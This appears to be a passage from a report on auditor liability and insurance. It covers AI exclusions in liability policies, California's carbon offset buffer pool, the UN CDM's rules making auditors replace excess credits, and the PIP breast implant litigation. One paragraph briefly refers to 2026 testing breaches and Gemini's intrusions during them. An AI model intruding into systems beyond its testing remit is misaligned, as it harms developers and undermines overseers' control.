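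### AI exclusions, filed and in use

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *The coverage gap*, an article on AI insurance, describes the two main forms:

- CG 40 47 excludes claims involving generative AI from both bodily-injury cover and advertising-injury cover.
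- CG 40 48 excludes them only from cover for personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel, and leaves cover for physical harm in place.

If a hospital chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the patient sues the auditor that approved the chatbot, CG 40 47 could remove any general liability cover the auditor had for the injury, but CG 40 48 would not. Either form could defeat an auditor's insurance claim if the auditor used a chatbot to write a report that libelled a developer. Neither form changes a professional indemnity or cyber policy, so the testing firm in the retailer's case would lose little cover.

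Wording proposed by the insurer W. R. Berkley is much broader, excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products or services that incorporate it. Insurers have filed AI exclusions for errors and omissions (E&O) policies as well as general liability. An AI auditor with Berkley's wording in its E&O policy would have almost no useful cover, because nearly every claim about its work would involve AI. Even an arithmetic error in a report could fall under the exclusion if the report was about an AI product.

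American liability insurers often have to defend a policyholder if the claimant's allegations, taken as true, would be covered. Because Berkley's wording includes the word "alleged", a claimant's assertion that AI was involved might also let the insurer refuse to defend an auditor, leaving the auditor to pay its own lawyers even if the claim is baseless.

Insurers have filed many more exclusions than they are known to use. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Approval allows an insurer to use the wording but does not require it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Policies renewed since January may already contain the ISO forms, but the filing figures do not show how many do.

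Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced. CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal in the next round of renewals. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. These exclusions would fit the testing breaches more closely than the existing forms do.

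The timing matters because professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. Suppose an auditor makes a mistake in a test in April 2026, renews its policy in January 2027 with a new AI exclusion, and receives a claim in March 2027. The 2027 policy applies but excludes the claim. The auditor might still be covered by its 2026 policy if it reported the incident to its insurer before that policy ended. But an auditor could easily miss that deadline. In the 2026 breaches, Irregular told the affected developers about the problem only in late July, about two months after Gemini's intrusions.

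### Why some insurers retreat and others sell

Insurers' main worry is that one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The Irregular breaches were a small example, because an insurer that covered the firm and all four developers could have faced several claims over related faults.

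Insurers also know too little about how their customers use AI. CSIS cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Two of the problems were the size of the largest possible loss and the fact that customers know more about their own systems than insurers do.

Insurers selling AI cover believe they can manage these problems by defining losses narrowly and checking customers before insuring them. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems when deciding whom to insure, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. These products mostly serve companies that build or use AI, and their published descriptions do not mention auditors as customers.

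| Seller | What the policy covers | Likely use to an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs below an agreed level | Little, because it covers the model's failure and not a negligent audit |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | Little, for the same reason |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against medium and large companies that use generative AI | Possible cover for an auditor's own use of AI tools |
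| HSB | Injury, property damage and advertising claims from small businesses' use of AI | Possible cover for a small auditor's own AI tools |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement and EU AI Act violations by companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models | None, unless the auditor develops or deploys its own model |
| Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox | Technology companies' professional mistakes, with an AI clause added | The closest match, if the policy treats auditing as a covered service |

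AIUC, which certifies AI systems before insuring them, offers limits of up to $50 million.

The ordinary technology E&O policies in the last row look most promising for auditors, but their prices barely reflect audit quality. Insurance Thought Leadership says that insurers set premiums by revenue, headcount, type of business and past claims, without assessing AI risks. A careful auditor and a careless one of the same size could pay the same premium until the careless one had a claim, which creates the adverse selection problem. An auditor would also need to check that the AI clause covers its opinions about other companies' systems as well as faults in its own software.

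It is too early to know whether the sellers are right. Claims are still rare, and Insurance Thought Leadership describes total premiums for dedicated AI liability cover as immaterial. It also says nobody has publicly shown how to turn a model's test results into a reliable estimate of future claims. Limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer protect an insurer from a very large loss on one customer, but much less from a thousand customers claiming at once.

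The history of cyber insurance gives the sellers some support, because over about 20 years insurers excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies and then built a separate product for them. CSIS also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover but did little to enforce good security. If cover for AI auditors develops the same way, it might pay victims without making audits more careful.

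CSIS wants governments to license IVOs so that insurers have reliable evidence about AI systems. Those IVOs would need professional indemnity cover for their own mistakes, and an insurer that used Berkley's wording could not sell them a useful policy.

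## Buffer pools for carbon offsets

When insurers won't sell suitable cover, an industry can try to insure itself. California's forest carbon market has done this for more than a decade with a buffer pool, a reserve of carbon credits that replaces credits when the carbon they represent is released into the atmosphere. The pool has covered losses, mainly from wildfires. It doesn't cover credits that an auditor approved but a project never earned, which California handles under separate rules.

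A carbon credit represents one metric ton of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. California limits emissions from its main polluters, who may use credits to cover a small part of what they emit. If a credit doesn't represent a real reduction, it lets a polluter emit a ton that nothing offsets. An outside verifier must check a project's data before the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), issues any credits. For forests, this check includes a survey on the ground. The project hires the verifier, much as a developer hires an AI auditor.

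California shares its carbon market with Québec. *Carbon Offsets* (Cullenward and Burtraw, 2022), a draft chapter for a state advisory committee, reports that polluters in California's market used almost 159 million offset credits between 2013 and 2020, and that forests supply about 80% of all credits.

### One forest and one fire

A forest project earns credits for holding more carbon than a baseline, which is an estimate of what the land would hold without the project. CARB's rules require the carbon to stay in the trees for at least 100 years. Few owners could guarantee that alone, so every project puts a share of its credits into the common pool. Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, list the rates:

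- 2% to 4% for wildfire, with lower rates for owners who actively manage the risk;
- 3% for disease and insects;
- 3% for other natural disasters, such as wind, ice and floods;
- 1% to 9% for financial and management failures, such as bankruptcy or excessive logging.

Suppose a tribe enrols a forest and qualifies for the lowest rate in each category. The rates compound, so the total is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.99), or 8.7%. If CARB issues 1 million credits, 87,000 go into the pool and the tribe can sell the other 913,000. At $16 each, the average price in late 2021, they would bring in about $14.6 million.

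A few years later, a fire kills trees that held 400,000 tons of carbon dioxide. The tribe reports the fire to CARB and has up to 23 months to survey the damage. It may deduct the carbon in any dead trees it turns into lumber or other long-lasting products. If that comes to 30,000 tons and a verifier confirms the figures, CARB cancels 370,000 credits from the pool. The credits the tribe sold remain valid, and the tribe owes nothing because the fire was beyond its control. If it had cut the trees down, it would have had to replace the credits itself.

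In this example, the pool pays out more than four times what the tribe put in, and other projects supply the remaining 283,000 credits. This is possible because the pool covers all the carbon in the trees, while the project contributes only a share of the credits it earned for carbon above the baseline. In a sample of 74 projects, Badgley and colleagues found that the forests held 447.5 million tons but had earned only 121.2 million credits. The projects had contributed almost 17% of those credits to the pool, enough to cover less than 5% of the carbon that could burn.

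Verra, a US non-profit that runs the largest crediting programme for companies that buy credits voluntarily, also keeps a pooled buffer. Its forestry and land projects contribute credits according to a risk score, and Verra cancels buffer credits after a loss. The score reflects how often natural disasters have struck the area, and a project that scores too badly can't earn credits. California's ratings ignore geography, so a forest in upstate New York contributes at the same rate for fire risk as one in the arid West. This invites adverse selection, because owners of fire-prone land contribute less than their risk warrants and owners of safer land contribute more.

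### Testing the 100-year promise

Badgley and colleagues found no analysis that justified California's contribution rates, so they tested whether the pool held enough for the risks it covered. They used the 148 forest projects that had received credits by 5 January 2022. Those projects had contributed 31.0 million credits to the pool, including about 6 million for wildfire.

The researchers laid maps of past fires over the project boundaries and found six projects with serious fire damage. The pool had already lost 1.1 million credits to fires at two of them, in 2015 and 2018. CARB had not yet confirmed losses from the other four, which burned in 2020 and 2021, so the researchers estimated those losses from satellite maps of tree deaths. The US Forest Service had published no suitable maps for two of those four projects, so the researchers used the death rate from a similar earlier fire.

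The low estimate assumes that fewer trees died in the worst-burned areas and that owners salvaged 30% of the dead wood, and it leaves out carbon in trees that were dead before the fire. The high estimate assumes more deaths and 10% salvage, and counts the older dead trees. Less than ten years into the programme, total losses came to between 5.7 million and 6.8 million credits, or 95% to 114% of the wildfire contributions meant to last a century.

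The study's estimate may be too low. It put the losses from three of the four recent cases at 4.3 million to 5.5 million credits, while the Climate Trust, an offset organisation, had put them at 6.8 million.

Fires had used up only about a fifth of the whole pool, and CARB can use any credit in it to cover any kind of accidental loss. The pool could still cover its losses if contributions for other risks were larger than necessary, so the researchers looked next at disease. They chose sudden oak death, which kills tanoak trees. Twenty projects had tanoaks, which together stored about 14.2 million tons of carbon dioxide.

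| Assumed deaths | Credits lost | Share of all disease and insect contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tanoak in 10 projects in cooler areas | 4.7 million | 82% |
| Half the tanoak in 17 projects that also have bay laurel, which spreads the disease | 6.3 million | 110% |
| 80% of the tanoak in all 20 projects | 9.1 million | 159% |

These scenarios are weaker evidence than the fire estimates, because CARB had not confirmed any losses from disease. But volunteers had found the disease inside one of the 20 projects and within 50 kilometres of all the others.

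The pool might never cover some of these deaths. CARB's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response*, which answers objections to its 2026 rule changes, explains that a project can't combine several years of small losses into one claim. The project's yearly carbon accounts should reflect such losses instead. A slow disease could therefore reduce the credits a project earns later without drawing on the pool. Anew, a company that has developed more than 25 projects for the programme, objected to the new rules on losses and warned that they could stop it investing in more forests.

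The study found no sign that the remaining contributions were too large. The rules do not mention drought, which has killed many trees in the American West. The contribution for bankruptcy and other financial failures never exceeds 9%. One analysis that the study cites estimates that even companies with the highest credit rating have about a 20% chance of defaulting within 100 years. The comparison is rough because a bankrupt owner's trees may survive.

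The main counterargument comes from the Climate Trust, which suggested that new projects in places with fewer fires, such as coastal Alaska, could refill the pool. Badgley and colleagues replied that new projects add risks as well as credits. A project that contributes 10% of its credits strengthens the pool only if it is likely to draw less than that from the pool over the next century, and the Climate Trust had not shown this for every type of risk.

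In January 2026, CARB described the programme's methods as "robust yet conservative". Its proposed changes did not alter the forest protocol, which sets the contribution rates. A state law, SB 840, requires CARB to update all its protocols by 1 January 2029 to reflect the best available science.

### The pool since 2022

The pool has shrunk since the study. *California's shrinking buffer pool* (Badgley, 2024) reports CARB data showing that the pool lost more than 3.4 million credits in the last quarter of 2023 and another 0.97 million in the next quarter.

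CARB can take years to cancel credits after a fire. In September 2025, CarbonPlan (2025), the non-profit where Badgley works, complained that losses from the 2020 Lionshead fire in Oregon were still not public and that the pool had not yet covered them. CARB and the registry that handles the project's paperwork had said that the project reported the loss properly and that technical reasons had kept the information from the public. During such a delay, the pool's published balance includes credits that the pool will have to give up.

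Two more projects burned in July 2026. Badgley (2026) estimated in *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects* that damage to the Opal Mountain project in Oregon would remove more than 500,000 credits from the pool, or roughly 2% of its remaining balance. He expected losses at least as large from the Colville project in Washington.

His figures imply a balance of about 25 million credits. If fires kept using up 5.7 million to 6.8 million credits a decade, with no new contributions or other losses, the pool would last about 37 to 44 years. It would last longer if new projects contributed credits, and run out sooner if fires worsened. In slides for a Climate Center webinar, Mason (2026) also warned that fire, drought and pests were draining the pool faster than its designers had planned.

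Most of the detailed criticism comes from CarbonPlan and its collaborators, but the declines in 2023 and 2024 appear in official data. There is strong evidence that the fire contributions were too low. It is less certain that the whole pool will fail, because that depends on a century of fires, diseases and new projects.

### Credits that nobody earned

Suppose instead that the tribe's survey contains an error and the verifier misses it. No trees burn, but 300,000 of the forest's 1 million credits never represented any carbon.

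A buffer pool covers carbon that is lost after being measured correctly, but it does not by itself cover credits that a verifier should never have approved. The error also weakens the pool, because 30% of the 87,000 credits that the tribe contributed represent no real carbon benefit, like the excess credits it sold. CARB might use those 26,100 credits to cover the loss when another forest burns.

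California's remedy for such errors is invalidation, in which CARB declares credits void and makes someone replace them. In the September 2024 version of the rules published by Justia, CARB can invalidate credits for three reasons:

- errors in the project's report overstated its climate benefit by more than 5%;
- the project broke environmental, health or safety laws;
- another programme also issued credits for the same project and period.

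The rules expressly state that the loss of carbon from a forest is not a reason for invalidation.

If CARB finds that the tribe's report overstated its carbon by 300,000 credits, anyone still holding credits from that report loses 30% of them. An oil refinery that has already used 200,000 to cover its emissions gets six months to replace 60,000. At $16 each, that would cost $960,000. If the refinery has gone out of business, the project's operator must replace the credits. The forest owner must replace invalidated forest credits issued on or before 1 July 2014, even if the company that used them is still in business.

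CARB also removes the 26,100 empty credits from the pool. The operator must replace some of them, in proportion to the share of the pool already consumed by accidental losses. If that share is 20%, the operator owes 5,220 credits.

The verifier pays nothing under these rules, although the state can still take enforcement action against anyone who broke the law. The verifier must hand over its records within 25 days. The refinery could try to sue the verifier for negligence, but because it didn't hire the verifier, it would probably face the same difficulty as the lender in *Ultramares*.

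Verra puts the cost on the project developer instead of the buyer. When Verra finds that it issued too many credits, it requires the developer to compensate, for example by cancelling an equal number of valid credits. Buyers keep the credits they bought. This is fairer to a buyer who had no part in the error, but it works only if the developer still has enough credits or money. Otherwise, the excess credits may remain in use. California's rule gives the regulator a better chance of getting replacements, because the buyers are large polluters that can usually afford them and need to stay in the market.

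### When the rules are wrong

A verifier may also apply a bad rule correctly. Badgley, Freeman and Hamman (2022) study this kind of failure in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*. California gives new projects a large first batch of credits if their forests hold more carbon than a regional average. An owner whose land naturally supports denser forest than the surrounding region could earn credits without storing any extra carbon.

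Neither remedy clearly covers those credits. The pool doesn't apply because no carbon has been lost, and CARB would struggle to find an error in a report that followed the protocol. Under the rules, a later update to a protocol also does not invalidate credits issued under the old version. This gives buyers certainty but leaves credits from a flawed protocol in place.

Baselines cause a related problem because they depend on guesses about timber markets and tree growth over the next century. A commenter on the 2026 rules told CARB that developers have a large incentive to choose a baseline that earns them more credits, and that verifiers struggle to find strong evidence against one. A verifier may therefore approve credits it suspects are excessive because it can't prove that they are. CARB replied that the comment was outside the scope of those rule changes.

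### Second verification and the time limit

CARB normally has eight years to invalidate a credit, counted from the end of the period in which the project stored the carbon. A second verification can shorten this to three years if a different firm completes it within three years of the credits' issue and gives a favourable opinion. Depending on the type of project, the second firm checks either the same report or a later one.

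The shorter limit gives owners a reason to pay for another check. If the check costs the tribe $50,000 and buyers will pay 10 cents more for each of its 913,000 credits, the tribe earns an extra $91,300, or $41,300 after paying for the check. The second firm might also catch the error in the survey. But the tribe chooses and pays that firm too, and benefits only if the firm approves the report. A firm that checks only a later report may have little reason to revisit an old mistake, and two firms that follow the same flawed protocol can both be wrong.

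In January 2026, CARB proposed to close two gaps in its rules. Forest projects can put off verification for up to six years, so some credits may have only about two years of the eight-year period left when CARB issues them. The proposal would start the period on the date of issue. It would also require every member of the second verification team to be new, because the existing rule allows a second firm to hire the people who did the first check.

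### Six investigations

Invalidation investigations have been rare. CARB's *Offset Credit Invalidation* lists six between 2014 and 2022. Five involved dairy farms, and one involved an Arkansas incinerator that destroyed ozone-depleting gases, which also warm the climate. None involved forests, although forests supply most of the credits. Forest verifiers may be doing good work, or errors in forest projects may be harder to prove.

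The incinerator case shows how many credits one problem can affect. CARB froze more than half of the 8 million credits it had issued, according to Carbon Pulse's *California clears livestock methane project in latest offset probe*. Its preliminary decision cleared most of the 4.3 million credits under investigation, according to Ecosystem Marketplace's *California May Void Some Carbon Offsets After Investigation*. EOS Climate opposed the decision and insisted that the plant had complied with federal waste and air laws. CARB still invalidated some of the credits in its final decision.

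Buyers risked having to pay for problems they could not easily have found. Market participants blamed this liability for a shortage of trading, according to Ecosystem Marketplace's *Invalidation Risk Still Shadows California Offsets Market*. Trading continued despite the risk, and credits from destroying ozone-depleting gases made up nearly 60% of the 2014 trades that reported a project type, at an average price of $9.70.

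### Insurance against invalidation

Some sellers take on this risk for buyers by promising to replace any credit that CARB invalidates. Traders call these "golden" credits. Whether a seller can keep the promise depends on its finances several years later.

Specialist insurers also sell cover for invalidation. In the refinery's case, a policy could pay the $960,000 cost of replacing its 60,000 credits, less any retention. CARB's final decision to invalidate the credits would trigger payment, so the refinery would not have to prove that the verifier was negligent or owed it a duty. It would receive the money soon after it had to buy the replacements, and the amount would be easy to calculate from the market price.

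This kind of insurance works best when a regulator investigates errors and publishes a clear finding. It would not help if CARB never invalidates the credits issued under a flawed protocol. An insurer can charge less for credits that have passed a second verification, because CARB has less time to invalidate them, but the discount rewards a favourable second opinion even if both firms missed the same error.

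A single finding can also affect many policies. If one insurer had covered all 4.3 million credits in the Arkansas investigation and CARB had voided them all, replacing them at $9.70 each would have cost about $42 million. An insurer would therefore need to limit its cover for any one facility or buy reinsurance.

An insurer that paid the refinery would usually have only the refinery's rights against the verifier, so it would find it as hard to recover the money as the refinery would.

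## Carbon auditors ordered to replace bad credits

California makes polluters replace invalid carbon credits and charges the verifier nothing. The United Nations' rules for the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a crediting scheme under the Kyoto Protocol climate treaty, instead required auditors to buy and give up replacement credits if their faulty reports led to excess credits.

A CDM project in a developing country, such as a wind farm, earned credits for the emissions it prevented. Industrialised countries could use the credits to meet part of their Kyoto targets. A 2008 draft decision from the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, gave totals of 19 auditors and about 202.8 million credits.

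The CDM called its auditors designated operational entities. They validated a project before it joined the scheme, checking among other things that it would not have gone ahead without income from credits. Later they verified how many tons of emissions it had saved. Projects chose and paid their own auditors. A ten-member Executive Board accredited the auditors and could inspect them at any time. It could also recommend that governments suspend an auditor, and the suspension took effect provisionally as soon as the Board recommended it.

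### Replacement in kind

The rule comes from decision 3/CMP.1, set out in UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for a clean development mechanism* (2005). It works in four steps:

1. The Board suspends an auditor or withdraws its accreditation, after offering it a hearing.
2. "Significant deficiencies" come to light in one of the auditor's reports.
3. The Board may appoint a different auditor to review that report, at the suspended auditor's expense.
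4. If the review finds excess credits, the suspended auditor has 30 days to acquire the same number and transfer them to the Board for cancellation.

The auditor owes credits rather than money. Buyers keep the credits they bought, and the cancellation makes up for the excess. Nobody has to prove that they relied on the report or that the auditor owed them a duty. The lender in *Ultramares* lost on the question of duty.

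Suppose an auditor charges $40,000 to verify a factory that captures methane. The auditor misses a faulty meter, and the Board issues 500,000 credits when the factory earned only 300,000, so the auditor owes 200,000 credits. The table uses two invented prices and assumes that the auditor makes a 10% profit on each job.

| | At $20 a credit | At $0.50 a credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacement | $4 million | $100,000 |
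| Multiple of the audit fee | 100 | 2.5 |
| Similar audits needed to earn that much profit | 1,000 | 25 |

The harm to the climate is the same in both columns, but one bill is 40 times the other. An auditor can't know the future price of credits when it sets its fee, and its own purchases could raise that price. Writing for the auditors' representative body, Avis (2010) warned in *Submission from the DOE/AIE Coordination Forum to the CDM Executive Board* that prices would probably climb once traders learned that a large auditor was under review.

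A mistake at validation could cost an auditor even more, because it can inflate the credits for every later year. Avis pointed out that an auditor who made such a mistake in 2005 might have to replace five years of credits, while one who made it in 2009 would have to replace only one.

### Three suspensions

An auditor owed nothing under the rule until the Board suspended it or withdrew its accreditation. The Board suspended three well-known firms between 2008 and 2010.

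The Board suspended its first auditor, the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas (DNV), on 28 November 2008. DNV validated about half of the projects that applied to join the scheme, according to International Rivers' *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended*. A spot check at its headquarters had found flaws in its internal auditing and a staff member who verified projects without proper qualifications, according to a Nature News report quoted in Opinion Dominion's *Offset disarray* (2008). The Board did not say which projects these problems affected. It reinstated DNV in February 2009, according to Öko-Institut's *A rating for DOEs* (2009).

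SGS United Kingdom followed in September 2009. It had verified almost half of the emission cuts registered under the scheme, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009). The Board had noticed that information about one project seemed inconsistent with earlier submissions, which raised doubts about SGS's verification work (CDM Executive Board, *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-conformities and Identified Corrective Actions*).

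In 2010, the Board suspended the German firm TÜV SÜD after a hearing and an appeal panel's assessment. International Rivers' *Outcomes of CDM Executive Board Meeting* reports that TÜV SÜD had approved projects despite its own concerns about whether they needed the credit income, and that some staff lacked technical experience. The firm had six months to correct the problems.

Suspension removed a large share of the market's auditing capacity at short notice. If DNV's share of new work had stayed at one half, the other 18 auditors would have needed to double their output to replace it. Holliday, in *DNV suspension hits CER issuance pipeline*, expected delays in issuing credits. By autumn 2009, the CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009) included a proposal to protect projects whose auditor had been suspended.

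Analysts thought the SGS suspension could raise credit prices. When the Board suspended TÜV SÜD, however, analyst Alessandro Vitelli expected little immediate change because so many other projects were already waiting for credits. Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* also notes that TÜV SÜD could finish existing work but not take on more.

Suspension did not clearly improve auditors. Öko-Institut, a German research institute, graded them for the conservation group WWF in 2009 and again in *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities* (Schneider and Mohr, 2010). SGS's score rose between the two ratings but DNV's fell, according to *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension* (Carbon Market Watch, 2010). The best auditor received a D and the worst an F. The comparison is rough because some of the work behind the 2010 grades may have predated the suspensions.

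### No known payment

No auditor is known to have replaced a credit under this rule. Avis wrote in October 2010, after all three suspensions, that the auditors' forum knew of no case in which the rule had been applied. The forum wanted a weaker rule, but the body it was writing to would have ordered any replacement and could easily have spotted a false claim. CMIA (2010), a trade association for carbon investors, had also searched governments' later instructions to the Board and found no mention of excess credits. The evidence for the years after 2010 is thinner.

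The reported reasons for the suspensions help explain why nobody paid. They mainly concerned staff, procedures and the quality of checks, and did not include a count of excess credits. To get that count, the Board would have had to identify deficient reports and have each one reviewed. It also had to suspend an auditor before it could collect anything. Suspension delayed projects that were not at fault and cut off income the auditor might need to buy replacement credits.

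CMIA doubted that the Board could collect from an auditor that refused to pay. The auditor might leave the industry or lack the assets to pay, and the rules did not specify which courts would enforce the debt.

### From strict liability to negligence

In September 2010 the Board asked for comments on a draft procedure for applying the rule, the research organisation IISD (2010) reported. The draft made auditors strictly liable, so they would owe replacement credits even if they had taken all reasonable care. It counted a deficiency as "significant" if it might have led to excess credits. Missing or misstating a fact, or misapplying a CDM rule, could be enough.

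Under the draft, the auditor would still owe 200,000 credits even if the factory's owner had forged the meter's records so well that no competent auditor would have noticed. The owner could keep the proceeds of the fraud. Avis argued that this would encourage project owners to lie. The campaign group CDM Watch nevertheless welcomed strict liability and considered it consistent with the governments' decision.

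The auditors objected mainly to being liable without having been negligent, though they also wanted a limit on what they could owe. Avis said insurers had agreed to cover auditors on the understanding that someone would first have to prove negligence. Under strict liability, auditors might have to insure each project separately, if they could get insurance at all, and insurers were unlikely to extend old policies to cover new rules. These are the auditors' accounts of their insurers' views, but the worry is plausible because an insurer cannot reward careful work with a lower premium if careful auditors owe as much as careless ones.

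CMIA argued that a rule based on gross negligence would deter bad work just as well, because no penalty can prevent an unavoidable mistake. But such a rule would let ordinary carelessness go unpunished and require the Board to prove fault. Avis wanted an even narrower test that defined negligence as "wilful neglect or misconduct", under which an auditor who forgot to check the meter might owe nothing.

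There was already some evidence that strict rules drove auditors away. The CDM let developers group many small projects into one programme and add more later without registering each one. Auditors were liable if they let in a project that didn't qualify. CMIA said auditors avoided most of these programmes and took only the easy ones. It feared they would also avoid complex projects and those in the poorest countries.

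According to IISD, the Board asked governments after the consultation to review the requirement to suspend an auditor first. Later UNFCCC workshop slides set out a new division of liability, in which nobody would be liable if the rules had been unclear and an auditor would be liable for misapplying a clear rule. If a project had misled its auditor in a way the auditor could not reasonably have detected, the Board might reduce the project's future credits.

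UNFCCC's *Recommendation of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2012) contains the Board's final proposal. It redefined a significant deficiency as a breach of the rules in force at the time that led either to a wrongly favourable validation or to excess credits above a minimum amount. The auditor would have to replace the excess only if the breach resulted from fraud or professional negligence, judged against the skill and care of experienced auditors in similar circumstances.

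In the factory example, an auditor who never checked the meter would probably have to replace the 200,000 credits. An auditor who broke a rule that most competent auditors also misunderstood would have to correct its report but would owe no credits. If the rule itself was wrong and the auditor followed it, the audit would not be deficient. In the last two cases, the proposal left the excess credits in use and required nobody to replace them.

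An outsider could report a suspect audit within three years of the audit but had to deposit $10,000, which the Board would refund only if it opened a review. If every step took its full time and nobody objected, appealed or asked for an extension, the process would last 298 days from the report to the deadline for replacing the credits. That included 90 days for the auditor to find replacement credits, up from 30. The Board would no longer have to suspend the auditor first.

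The proposal would have applied only to reports submitted from 1 January 2013, so it would not have covered the work that led to the earlier suspensions. Governments also had to approve it and were due to consider it in Doha in late 2012. It set no limit on how many credits a negligent auditor could owe.

### Proposals for a cap and a reserve

Betzenbichler (2011), in *Call for public input on the draft procedure for addressing significant deficiencies*, had asked for such a limit on the auditors' behalf. He proposed capping an auditor's payment at ten times its fees for the affected work, and at $3 million for all the projects under investigation. At a 10% profit margin, ten times the fee would still equal the profit from 100 similar jobs. The UN would use the payment to cancel credits it had already collected from projects.

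The auditor in the factory example would pay up to $400,000. That would buy 20,000 credits at $20 each, a tenth of the excess, or 800,000 credits at $0.50 each, four times the excess. A dollar cap makes the auditor's risk easier to insure, but it no longer guarantees that the excess credits are replaced.

Avis had suggested filling that gap with a reserve. Each auditor would carry enough insurance to replace a set percentage of all the credits it had approved, and would owe no more than that. The reserve, funded by a levy on every project's credits, would cover the rest. If an auditor had approved 10 million credits and the percentage was 2%, its insurance would cover 200,000. After an error of 500,000 credits, the reserve would supply the other 300,000. The reserve would also cover the excess when the project could not and the auditor was bankrupt or not at fault.

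CMIA proposed a similar "CER Cancellation Pool" (CER was the official name for a CDM credit), with a target of perhaps 10 million credits. A 2% levy would fill it in five years if projects earned 100 million credits a year. Unlike California's buffer pool, it would cover credits that no project had earned. But it would exclude cases where the auditor had committed fraud or gross negligence, so a bankrupt auditor's worst errors could still go uncovered.

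A flat levy also creates moral hazard. The factory would contribute only 4,000 of its 200,000 excess credits and could sell the other 196,000. Its owner would have little reason to choose a stricter auditor. Avis expected auditors, at least, to stay careful because they would almost certainly lose their accreditation after an error larger than their insurance covered.

### The Paris Agreement's successor

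Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement created a new UN crediting scheme that also relies on accredited auditors. The CDM required its auditors to have "sufficient arrangements" to cover their legal and financial liabilities. UNFCCC's 2023 paper *Development of Article 6.4 mechanism accreditation standards and procedures* points out that the decision that set the new scheme's basic rules has no such requirement.

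The paper proposed adding a broader requirement to the accreditation standard, that auditors cover all liabilities from their work anywhere in the world. The auditors' forum replied that no insurer could tell what "all liabilities" meant in a scheme with no track record. It suggested limiting the required insurance to a multiple of the auditor's expected yearly turnover from this work, such as three, five or ten times. At five times, an auditor with $2 million of turnover would need $10 million of cover, enough to replace 500,000 credits at $20 each.

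UNFCCC's *Article 6.4 accreditation*, the procedure in force since 10 October 2025, gives the scheme's Supervisory Body five options after a spot check: confirm the auditor's accreditation, order corrections, place the auditor under observation, suspend the auditor, or withdraw its accreditation. None of these requires the auditor to replace credits. A requirement to carry liability insurance therefore does not lead to a payout unless another rule, a contract or a court judgment makes the auditor owe money.

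## European product certifiers and the breast implant scandal

European courts have spent more than a decade deciding whether a certifier owes anything to people hurt by a product it approved. The main dispute concerns breast implants filled with industrial silicone. The certifier, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, won a leading case in Germany but has lost in France over the same audits.

In the EU, organisations called notified bodies, most of them private firms, approve many risky products, from pacemakers to lifts. A national government designates each one and notifies the European Commission. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Once it has a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU. Medical devices need this mark to enter the market, according to National Law Review.

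### Thirteen audits at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, hired TÜV Rheinland to check its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, TÜV Rheinland approved the system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified the implants' design, which specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil.

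By then PIP had been using a different gel for more than a year. It contained industrial silicone that was seven times cheaper than the medical grade, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel whenever they learned an audit was coming. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. French government inspectors found the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later.

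About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed. Estimates of the number of women affected worldwide range from 300,000 (Le Quotidien du Médecin) to 400,000 (DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*). The gel could cause inflammation, and a 2012 British report found that PIP implants ruptured twice as often as others, according to DW's *PIP breast implants*.

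PIP could not pay, so some women turned to its insurer, Allianz. A court in Avignon ordered Allianz to pay €4,000 in one case. Allianz said the authorities had forced it to insure PIP and that PIP had deceived it, but a court in Toulon refused to cancel the policies, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. An appeal court later accepted the claims of 29 women against Allianz but rejected those of two who had their operations in Italy and Canada, the publication reported. For most victims, that left TÜV Rheinland as the only defendant with substantial money.

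### Schmitt's case in Germany

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 for non-material harm, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what medical device law required of a notified body, and whether a patient could sue one for failing to meet those requirements.

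The EU court ruled on 16 February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the law, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

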